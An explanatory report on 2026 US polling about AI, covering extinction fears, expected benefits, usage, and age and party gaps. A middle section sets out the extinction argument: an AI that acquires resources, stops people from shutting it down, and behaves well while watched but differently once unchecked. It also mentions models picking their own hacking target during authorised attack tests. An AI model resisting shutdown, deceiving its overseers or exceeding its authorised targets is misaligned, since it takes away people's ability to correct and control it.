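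Few Americans treat extinction from AI as an urgent political issue. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought it likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, didn't put AI in their top two.

It goes too far to say these voters "don't care", as the headline on Jain's article does, because a voter who can't afford rent may put housing and prices first and still care about AI. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their lives. Many voters may also doubt that their vote can do anything about it.

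Rethink Priorities found a similar lack of everyday worry in 2023, when 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are more than three years old, and concern about AI may have grown since. But they show why many people saying they are worried in a poll doesn't necessarily mean that they worry about the problem day to day.

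In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, so lack of experience with AI doesn't explain the fear either. In the 2024 survey, concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the national figure. Frequent users may worry more because of other differences, such as age, rather than because they use AI.

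### The warnings of September 2026

Respondents had heard a good deal about this danger in the weeks before the October poll. By mid-September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and the billionaire Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, explained that industry leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage.

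Americans were divided over why AI executives warn that their own products might kill everyone. In the Public First poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings genuinely believed them, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are right, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, because a person can doubt that a company will behave responsibly and still believe what its chief executive says about the danger.

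The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in an August Reuters/Ipsos poll to 39% in one that ended on September 20, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026). That was the highest level since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

A three-point rise may be due to chance. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be about 4 points, and with about 2,000 in each it would be 3. The Reuters/Ipsos question also covered every effect of AI on society, and other news about AI came out during those weeks. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life changed little between March and September.

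Neither question was about extinction. In the poll Jain reported, registered voters answered a question about it before the warnings, and 27% called it "likely". That is 6 points below the October result, which is the share of all adults who saw a "high risk". The differences in population and wording could easily account for the gap, so the warnings may have had no effect on this fear.

An earlier wave of warnings suggests that any increase in concern might not last. YouGov's 2023 polls came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of certain AI systems. By the end of 2024, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race had fallen from 46% to 36%. That drop is well beyond the margin of error of about 4 points, though the margin is only approximate because YouGov's respondents are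 volunteers. One plausible reason for the drop is that the letter had fallen out of the news. YouGov later found that concern had risen again after March 2025.

Far more Americans want to slow AI down than the third who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of these people presumably had reasons other than extinction, such as protecting jobs.

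Some critics of the warnings argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from more immediate harms. The October ranking doesn't seem to show this, since even after weeks of news about extinction, more people saw a high risk of hacking, job losses, dependence on AI and inequality than of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Neither poll rules out a smaller effect, because fears of the more immediate harms might have been even higher without the warnings.

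### The argument that AI could cause extinction

The usual argument begins with AI companies trying to build systems that outperform people at almost every kind of mental work, including planning, persuasion and science. Developers train such a system by rewarding the behavior they want, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't be certain what it will do in situations that never came up in training. It may therefore pursue a goal slightly different from the one they intended.

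According to this argument, a very capable AI could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and energy, and harder to achieve after someone switches the system off. The AI would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, which turns everything it can reach into paper clips. It does this to people too, without hating them, because they are in its way and contain atoms it can use.

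People who find the argument convincing can point to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a target that OpenAI's models apparently chose themselves. But the break-in was a very weak version of what the argument predicts, because OpenAI had told the models to attempt attacks.

AI might also contribute to extinction by helping people do something catastrophic, such as designing a deadly virus or starting a nuclear war. ABC described the item as extinction "due to the growth of AI", which includes this kind of misuse. Some of the 33% may have been thinking mainly of misuse, which Quinnipiac found worries more Americans than autonomous AI does.

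Many Americans accept the first step of the argument but not its conclusion. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and 22% thought the same of extinction within 50 years. At least 45% therefore accepted the first idea but not the second, either because they doubted a later step or because they expected extinction to take longer than 50 years.

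For extinction to happen through loss of control, several things have to go wrong:

probability of extinction = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people build AI more capable than themselves, p₂ that its goals conflict with human survival, p₃ that people fail to stop it, and p₄ that everyone dies as a result. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The following numbers are invented:

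| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worried person | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Less worried person | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% |

Neither person is certain about any step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of nine. This helps explain why some AI researchers put the probability far below 1% and others above 50%, even when they know the same facts. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, as an insurer can with house fires.

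Some skeptics doubt that a system with badly mistaken goals would ever gain much power. They argue that companies test AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and that a system that misunderstood what people wanted would fail those tests and lose its customers. The usual reply is that a capable system could understand what people wanted and behave accordingly while they were watching, then act differently once they could no longer stop it.

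Others argue that intelligence doesn't lead so easily to power. An AI that designed a new weapon would still have to get someone to build it, and factories and laboratory experiments take time however clever the designer is. Killing every person on Earth, including those on remote islands, would be much harder than causing a terrible disaster. People who worry about extinction answer that an AI could wait until companies and armies had put it in charge of factories and weapons, which they might do willingly because it worked better than people.

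Much of the disagreement is about whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure. Engineers have usually made technology safer by learning from accidents, and aviation became very safe this way after many fatal crashes. If AI systems become more capable gradually, companies and governments could have time to learn from incidents like the one at Hugging Face and correct their mistakes before a failure causes human extinction. Those who take the extinction risk most seriously doubt that this would work with an AI more capable than its makers, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

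## The benefits few Americans expect

About as many Americans saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%) as saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. Fewer saw a big chance of the other benefits that ABC News reported: US dominance in the technology (30%), people becoming more productive (20%) and many new jobs (13%). Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats about easier tasks, US dominance and new jobs.

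On productivity, only 38% saw little or no chance of the benefit, fewer than the 42% who gave neither the top nor the bottom answer. Few of the 42% can have skipped the question, since the topline shows that no more than 2% skipped any of the 13 items about which party people trusted more (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). About four in ten Americans therefore seem to think higher productivity is possible but aren't sure of it. On new jobs, by contrast, a majority saw little or no chance.

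US dominance is an odd item to count as a benefit, because people who dislike the idea of one country dominating AI could still see a big chance of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents were much gloomier about a related subject, AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% expected a positive impact over the next 10 years, 43% a negative one, and 30% weren't sure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because AI could make the rivalry more dangerous even if the United States stays ahead.

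### Comparing the harms with the benefits

People may need a lower probability to call something a "high risk" than a "big chance", because they can also take "high risk" to mean how bad a harm would be. Someone might well call a 30% chance of hackers shutting down a hospital a high risk, but might not call a 30% chance of AI making everyday tasks easier a big chance.

Annenberg avoided this problem by putting good and bad effects on a single scale, from "very positive" to "very negative". It asked about AI's impact on 13 areas, some in February and March 2026 and others in June and July, so small differences between areas may only reflect when the questions were asked.

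| Area | Very positive | Very negative | All positive | All negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 28% | 8% | 57% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 10% | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| Government services | 5% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| The economy | 5% | 16% | 19% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 4% | 32% | 12% | 58% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 2% | 45% | 6% | 69% |

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every area except medical research. The different labels in the October poll therefore can't be the only reason the harms drew more top answers than the benefits, though they may have widened the gap. Ipsos could measure the labels' effect by asking half the sample about a "high risk" of job losses and the other half about a "big chance" of them.

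The share of positive answers also depends on whether a survey offers a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five probability-based surveys, including the October poll. In a June survey, Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos' question about society had no middle answer, and 42% called AI good. Some of that 42% would probably have chosen a middle answer. Still, Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys.

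### Medicine and science

Americans are more hopeful about medicine and science, which none of the four benefits covers. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances in September 2026, although pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall. YouGov also reported that month that many Americans expected big benefits from AI. Annenberg's results suggest that medical discoveries could have ranked first among the benefits in the October poll. They would probably still have ranked below hacking and job losses, since only 28% expected a very positive impact even on medical research.

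Americans are less hopeful about AI in their own treatment. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 43% expected it to do more good than harm in health care, while 45% expected more harm. Even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% would want both the AI and a human.

### How many Americans use AI

Americans have low expectations of AI even though most of them use it. Estimates of how many do vary because pollsters count different things. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) counted people who had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) covers only chatbots. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* gives the share who use AI tools "often", and *Near-daily AI use among US adults has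 more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) covers the heaviest users.

| Source | Date | What counts as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Any use of or interaction with AI in the past month | 79% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | A large language model in the past week | 65% |
| Southern | Published June 2026 | AI chatbots | 49% |
| Ipsos | Published August 2026 | AI tools "often" | 24% |
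| Edelman | August 2026 | AI at least six days a week | 19% |

Most surveys show use growing quickly. Edelman put use at only 8% in March, and Rainie and Anderson put it at 52% in early 2025. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share using AI for writing at least weekly rose from 12% to 17% in a year.

Annenberg, by contrast, found that the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between its two surveys, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Most of the same people answered both times. School holidays may explain part of the drop, but use also fell among people aged 65 and over. The longer trend is almost certainly upward, but the speed of recent growth is less certain than Edelman's figures suggest.

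People mostly use AI to find things out. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, 28% to write something, 27% for school or work projects and 27% to analyze data. One in five had asked it for medical advice and 15% for personal advice, while 5% had used it for companionship. Another 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools.

### Why so many users expect so little

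The shares expecting benefits are low partly because a "big chance" is a high bar. According to Ipsos, 44% of US adults say AI tools are making them more productive at work, more than twice the share who saw a big chance of AI making people more productive. Someone whose productivity has improved modestly can agree with the first statement but may not think the improvement is large enough to answer "big chance" to the second.

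The 44% is surprisingly high, however. About four in ten American adults don't have a job, and in Ipsos' June survey for Groundwork Collaborative, 36% of workers never used AI at work. That would mean only about 38% of adults use AI at work (0.6 × 0.64). Some respondents may have agreed with a pleasant-sounding statement without much thought, or the figure may describe only people with jobs.

Another possible reason is that people already take the benefits for granted. The October question was about the growth of AI, so someone who has used a chatbot for two years might expect little further improvement. This can apply to only some of the public, since Rainie and Anderson found that 18% thought AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, while 45% expected it to do so within five years. People also called hacking a high risk after AI had already broken into several systems, so their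 answers don't seem to exclude everything that has already happened.

Disappointing experience could matter more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. If users have to check everything, AI may save them little time:

average time with AI = time to prompt and check + share of failures × time to do the task alone

Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to write the instructions and 35 to check and correct the draft, but one draft in five is so bad that the user has to start over without AI. The average time is 45 + 0.2 × 60, or 57 minutes, which saves only 3. If only one draft in twenty were that bad, AI would save 12 minutes. People who last tried AI a year or two ago may therefore underestimate what it could do for them now.

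But most users don't seem to be disappointed. Rainie and Anderson report that most had generally positive reactions to their own use, for example because AI had helped them learn new things, though 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month were evenly split on its impact on the country over the next decade (29% positive and 29% negative). Among people who hadn't used it at all, 9% were positive and 54% negative.

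This doesn't prove that using AI makes people more hopeful, because people who expect little from it have less reason to use it, and those who had a bad experience may have stopped. Even among the frequent users, 57% expected a negative impact on jobs and only 16% expected a positive one.

General distrust probably lowers expectations too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, and 25.6% thought it could tell true from false. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 68% said AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI to make tasks easier, 78% said to replace human workers, and 78% said to give the companies more power.

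Distrust can't explain all the answers, though. If people answered every question out of dislike for AI, they wouldn't be so hopeful about medical research. They seem to expect more from AI when it helps experts solve hard problems than when it changes how everyone else lives and works.

### What counts as higher productivity

The answers on jobs and productivity look inconsistent if productivity means output per hour of work, as economists define it. If AI lets a company handle 1,000 customer orders a day with 60 employees instead of 100, each employee handles about 17 orders instead of 10, and productivity rises by two-thirds. AI that eliminates many jobs would normally raise productivity, yet 65% of Americans saw a high risk of many job losses and only 20% saw a big chance of higher productivity.

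This is probably because most people use the word differently. ABC's paraphrase, that AI would make "people more productive", sounds like individuals getting more done. A worker who loses a job to AI hasn't become more productive, and the 60 who remain may only feel busier. AI can also make a task easier without raising productivity. Someone who uses it to write emails with less effort but spends just as long on them produces the same output. This may be one reason why more people expected easier tasks than higher productivity.

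Workers' own reports suggest that AI helps many of them. Ipsos found that 62% of workers in 32 countries said it had saved them time in the past year. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents to a June 2025 US Census Bureau survey said AI had made them more productive. But people rarely time themselves, and they can't know how long the same task would have taken without AI.

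Randomized trials are more reliable because they compare similar work done with and without AI. Their results vary a lot from task to task. AI cut radiologists' reading by almost half in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but it didn't make software developers significantly faster at working with unfamiliar tools. Someone who has used AI only for tasks like the developers' could reasonably doubt that it makes people more productive.

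Large gains for some workers can also be hard to see in the whole economy. In Ipsos' June survey, 17% of employed Americans used AI at work every day. Suppose each of them saves one hour in an eight-hour day and spends it on equally useful work, while nobody else gains anything. If these workers produce as much as everyone else to begin with, the effect on national productivity is:

gain = 0.17 × (8 / 7 − 1) = 0.024

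That is 2.4% in total, or about 0.6 percentage points a year if it builds up over four years. American productivity has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, but the rate varies widely from year to year, so an increase of this size would be easy to miss. Most people wouldn't notice it in their pay or in prices either.

### Good for me, bad for society

Americans view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society, both in the October poll and in the February Pew Research Center survey, which asked about the next 20 years.

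| Poll | Effect on | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | Themselves | 50% | 49% | +1 |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Society | 42% | 57% | −15 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Themselves | 23% | 31% | −8 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Society | 16% | 40% | −24 |

In both polls, the balance of opinion on AI's effects was 16 points better for people themselves than for society. Pew recorded far fewer positive views because it offered a middle answer and a "not sure" option.

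Probably more than 8% of Americans judged AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society, although October's positive shares (50% for themselves and 42% for society) differ by only 8 points. Some people probably think AI is good for society but bad for them, such as an illustrator who has lost customers to AI but expects it to help cure diseases. If 5% of Americans hold that view, about 13% must hold the opposite one to produce the 8-point difference.

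Optimism about oneself and better knowledge of one's own situation probably explain part of this difference, and they may also help explain the gap between people's fears for the job market and for their own jobs. People also have more control over their own use, since they can stop using a chatbot but can't stop employers or criminals from using one. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of large language model users said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, while 55% of all adults weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically.

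The two verdicts can also both be right, because some personal benefits come at other people's expense. In the Census Bureau survey, 4.5% of respondents, equivalent to about 12 million people, said their household had used AI instead of hiring a human, which saves the household money but takes work away from someone else.

In other cases the benefit disappears once everyone has it. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs and each sends 10 applications. The first person to use AI can send 20 and improve their chances. Once all of them do the same, there are still only 500 jobs, but employers have 20,000 applications to read instead of 10,000. Anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind, so each applicant may find it useful even though the group has gained nothing.

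Even people's views of AI's effect on their own lives are less favorable when they look ahead. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 55% thought it would do more harm than good. ABC describes the October question in the present tense, while Quinnipiac asked what AI will do, though the polls also differ in other ways. Some Americans may find AI useful now and still expect it to make their lives worse.

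## Greater unease among younger adults

Adults under 30 view AI more negatively than older Americans do. In the October poll, 65% of them said AI is bad for society, compared with 59% of people aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 and over. ABC News also reported that 80% of adults under 30 opposed building a data center in their own community, compared with 69% of people aged 65 and over.

On the five harms, the published results contain only one figure for a particular age group. Among adults under 50, 67% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The figure for all adults was 62%, and about 53% of American adults are under 50, so the share among older people must have been about 56%:

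(62 − 0.53 × 67) / 0.47 = 56

The gap between the two halves of the adult population is about 11 points, but it doesn't show whether people in their twenties differ from people in their forties. ABC News reported only that majorities in every age group feared hacking and job losses, so young adults could be more or less afraid of these than older people. It gave no results by age for inequality or extinction. The poll therefore shows that young adults think worse of AI as a whole, but not that they fear each harm more.

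### Testing the 12-point gap

Adults under 30 made up a small part of the sample, so chance could have affected their figure by several points. ABC didn't publish the size of each age group. As an illustration, suppose Ipsos interviewed 400 people under 30 and 1,700 aged 40 and over. The margin of error for the difference between them is then:

1.96 × √( 0.65 × 0.35 / 400 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,700 ) = 0.052

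With a margin of error of about 5 points, the true gap probably lies between 7 and 17 points. If Ipsos asked only half the sample this question, the margin would be between 7 and 8 points, still well below the 12-point gap. Most of the uncertainty comes from the younger group, so interviewing every American aged 40 and over would have reduced the margin only from 5.2 points to 4.7.

People in their thirties may be less negative than adults under 30, or may hold much the same view. If there were 400 of them too, the margin of error for the 6-point difference between the two groups would be almost 7 points.

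### How young adults' views have changed

Young Americans used to be the least concerned about AI. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
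| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped at every age between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. After 2023, it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, while it changed little in the other two groups.

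Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, wrote that the youngest adults had gone from being the most enthusiastic about AI's potential to being among the most skeptical. They were clearly the most enthusiastic age group in 2021, when 25% were more excited than concerned, and that share had fallen to 11% by 2026. It is less certain that they are now among the most skeptical, because people aged 65 and over were still slightly more concerned, and people aged 30 to 49 were only 4 points behind the youngest.

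The topline from Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the full sample of 3,488 adults, but the margin for any single age group is much wider. If each survey included about 400 people under 30, the margin for a change between two years would be about 7 points. The 8-point rise since 2025 barely exceeds that margin, while the 16-point rise since 2024 is far too large to be chance.

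The people in the under-30 group also changed between 2021 and 2026. Everyone who was 25 to 29 in 2021 had left it by 2026, and people who had been 13 to 17 had joined. These newcomers make up about five-twelfths of the group. If 31% of those who stayed were still more concerned than excited, as in 2021, nearly 90% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited for the total to reach 55%. That is very unlikely. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

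Gallup found a similar change with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, compared with 39% of all adults in 2026. The 11-point increase from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group.

Pew's oldest respondents were the most concerned, while the October poll's youngest were the most negative, probably because the questions were worded differently. Pew asked about people's feelings about AI in daily life. When Pew asked in February about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, the order by age was closer to October's. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those aged 65 and over.

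Part of that difference exists because older people were less sure. In the oldest group, 21% said they didn't know what AI would do to society, compared with 8% of the youngest. If unsure people are excluded, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect, which reduces the gap from 13 points to 8. The same adjustment reduces the gap on AI's effect on themselves from 9 points to about 3. The October poll offered no "not sure" answer, so some older people without a firm opinion had to choose between good and bad.

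### Polls in which young adults are more hopeful

Two polls from May 2026 seem to contradict this. CBS News found that 57% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 65% to 70% in the older groups. YouGov (2026) found that 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, more than in any other age group. Young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to create economic gains for everyone (45%, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over).

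The CBS result can be reconciled with the others because CBS measured the level of opinion in one month, while Pew and Gallup measured the change over several years. A group's opinion can change faster than any other group's and still be the mildest. In Pew's 2024 survey, 61% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, below the figures for people aged 30 to 64, and they caught up only in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the figure for adults under 30 remained below the national average even after a large rise.

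People also consider more than the number of jobs in the country when they decide whether AI is good or bad for society. A 24-year-old might expect AI to create nearly as many jobs as it eliminates and still dislike its effects on art, friendship or war.

The optimism in the YouGov poll is harder to explain this way, since its question was about society, as October's was. The polling method may be a factor, because YouGov conducted both May polls with its panel of volunteers, and careless answers in such panels are especially common among people who say they are under 30. In the CBS poll, 13% of adults under 30 said government policy "certainly" will ensure that AI is used in appropriate ways, compared with 3% to 5% of older adults, which could be a sign of such answers.

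Careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If 65% of young adults really expected fewer jobs, the same as the public as a whole, a quarter of the young respondents would have had to pick one of CBS's three answers at random to bring the figure down to 57%. Some of the optimism among young adults in these polls is probably genuine.

### The search for a first job

People looking for their first job have the most to lose if employers use AI instead of hiring beginners, and payroll studies of young workers give them some reason to worry. In Axios' August poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 35% said that finding a job would be very difficult if they were looking today, and another 43% said it would be somewhat difficult. Only 3% said they had lost a job to AI, while 24% knew somebody who had, so much of the fear must come from what young people hear and expect.

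Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) linked falling excitement about AI to growing concern about jobs and society. Pew's figures allow a rough test of this link because they show how both opinions changed in each age group between 2024 and 2026.

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
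| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 points |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

Age groups whose pessimism about jobs grew more also had larger increases in concern about AI. Worries about jobs may be driving the change, but there are only four groups, and the smaller changes could be due to chance. It could also be that people who come to dislike AI for other reasons then become more pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

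YouGov's May poll found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. Of those who were very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. Yet adults under 30 were also the most optimistic age group, so worry about work can't be the only influence on their view of AI. Some of young adults' worry may also reflect low income rather than youth, because people with family incomes under $50,000 were more worried than those with higher incomes (56% compared with 47%).

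### Using AI, at school and in creative work

Frequent use can't explain why adults under 30 were 9 points more likely than people aged 30 to 49 to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. In Pew's February survey, the two groups used chatbots about as much, with 31% of adults under 30 and 34% of people aged 30 to 49 using one every day. Young adults' dislike of AI could still come from experience, since they know it well. In the survey, 66% of them used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over.

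Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the pattern either. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, concern about AI increased with knowledge. Of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Generation Z knew more about AI than baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). If knowledge were all that mattered, about 40% of Generation Z and 36% of baby boomers would have been very concerned, but the actual figures were 35% and 39%.

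Heavy chatbot use may have more to do with the fear of losing the ability to decide. ABC reported that this fear was more common among adults under 50, and Pew found that 63% of adults under 50 use chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64. One in five adults under 30 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64. People who have asked a chatbot what to do about a breakup can probably imagine becoming dependent on it more easily than people who have never used one.

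Younger adults also encountered the technology earlier in life. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the adults under 30 in the October poll were about 14 to 25 years old, and many were still at school or college. They had to decide whether to let it do their homework, often while classmates were using it for theirs. There is little direct evidence that this turned them against AI. Quinnipiac found that 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier, but those figures cover adults of all ages.

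The evidence on creative work is better. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults under 30 thought using chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 14% of people aged 30 to 49, 7% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those aged 65 and over. Older people are less likely to use chatbots at all, so a fairer comparison counts only the users:

share of users who see harm = share of all adults who see harm / share who use chatbots

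This gives 30% for the youngest group (20 / 66), 23% for the next, 17% for the third and 9% for the oldest. The youngest users are about three times as likely as the oldest to think chatbots have made them less creative. Even so, slightly more young adults said chatbots helped their creativity (25%) than said they hurt it. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age, however, in how people thought chatbots affected their productivity or relationships.

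### A wider pessimism

Young adults may dislike AI partly because they are unhappy with the state of the country. Cyrus Beschloss, head of the company that ran the poll for Axios, said young people are "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI is an easy thing to blame. In that poll, 48% called the national economy poor, and 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, a larger share than chose either the Democrats or the Republicans.

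Axios' poll had no older respondents for comparison, but a February 2026 poll by the October poll's partners did. Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) asked whether the economy had improved or worsened since Trump became president. Among adults under 30, 55% said it had gotten worse, compared with 51% of people in their thirties and about 45% of those aged 40 and over. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was about 10 points, almost as large as the 12-point gap on AI.

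The resemblance makes general pessimism a plausible explanation, but it doesn't prove that the same people gave both answers. A table showing how young adults who were content with the economy felt about AI would be much more informative. The economy question also mentioned Trump, and young adults are more likely to disapprove of him, so some may have been judging the president rather than the economy.

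Young people's distrust seems more specific than a dislike of everything. They trust the technology itself more than their elders do. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 26% of Generation Z thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. But they are more suspicious of the organizations that use it. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Quinnipiac found that 69% of Generation Z opposed the military using AI to select targets, compared with 51% of all adults, and that 58% opposed military surveillance with AI, compared with 36% of baby boomers.

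This could explain why so many young people use AI and still call it bad for society. In Axios' poll, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. That same summer, Pew recorded their highest level of concern. A person can become comfortable with a chatbot while growing more worried about how employers and armies will use the same technology.

### How much party explains

Young Americans are less likely than older ones to be Republicans, and Republicans are less negative about AI. The age gap could therefore be partly a party gap. In the October poll 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans said AI is bad for society. If age made no difference within each party, the figure for any age group would depend only on its mix of parties:

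expected share = 63% × Democrats + 58% × independents + 47% × Republicans

The mixes in this table are invented, but they are roughly the kind of difference that polls find.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Expected to say AI is bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 35% | 45% | 20% | 57.6% |
| Older group | 28% | 37% | 35% | 55.6% |

In this example, party accounts for 2 of the 12 points of difference in the poll. The result is similar for a real mix of young adults, Axios' respondents, who were 37% Democrats, 29% independents and 26% Republicans. If the remaining respondents are left out, the formula gives 56.9%, only 1.3 points above the older group in the table.

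No other party mix could close the gap, because even if every adult under 30 were a Democrat, the formula would give 63%, below the 65% that Ipsos found. So in at least one party, young people must be more negative about AI than the party's average. The poll's published results don't show which one. If it is the Republicans, the party otherwise most favorable to AI is divided by age in a way the overall age gap doesn't show.

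## Greater unease among Democrats

Democrats saw more danger and less benefit in AI than Republicans did on every item in the October poll with available party percentages. The table shows the results ABC News published for all three groups, with the largest differences between Democrats and Republicans first.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
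| High risk of rising economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
| Big chance of US dominance in AI | 25% | 27% | 41% | 16 points |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points |
| Big chance of easier everyday tasks | 29% | 33% | 42% | 13 points |

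For hacking and job losses, ABC News reported only that majorities of all three groups saw a high risk. The poll also found that 55% of Democrats said AI was bad for them personally, while 57% of Republicans said it was good for them.

If the sample included about 740 Democrats and as many Republicans, the margin of error for the difference between them is a little over 5 points, or 7 to 8 points on questions put to only half the sample. All six gaps are larger than that. The gaps of 13 and 16 points are too close together to rank, so inequality is the only item with a clearly larger gap than the others.

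Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all six items. On US dominance, for example, they were 2 points from Democrats and 14 from Republicans. Republicans' unusual calm therefore needs at least as much explanation as Democrats' unease.

### How the parties changed places

A few years ago, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. The table shows the share of each party who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI.

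| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | About 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |

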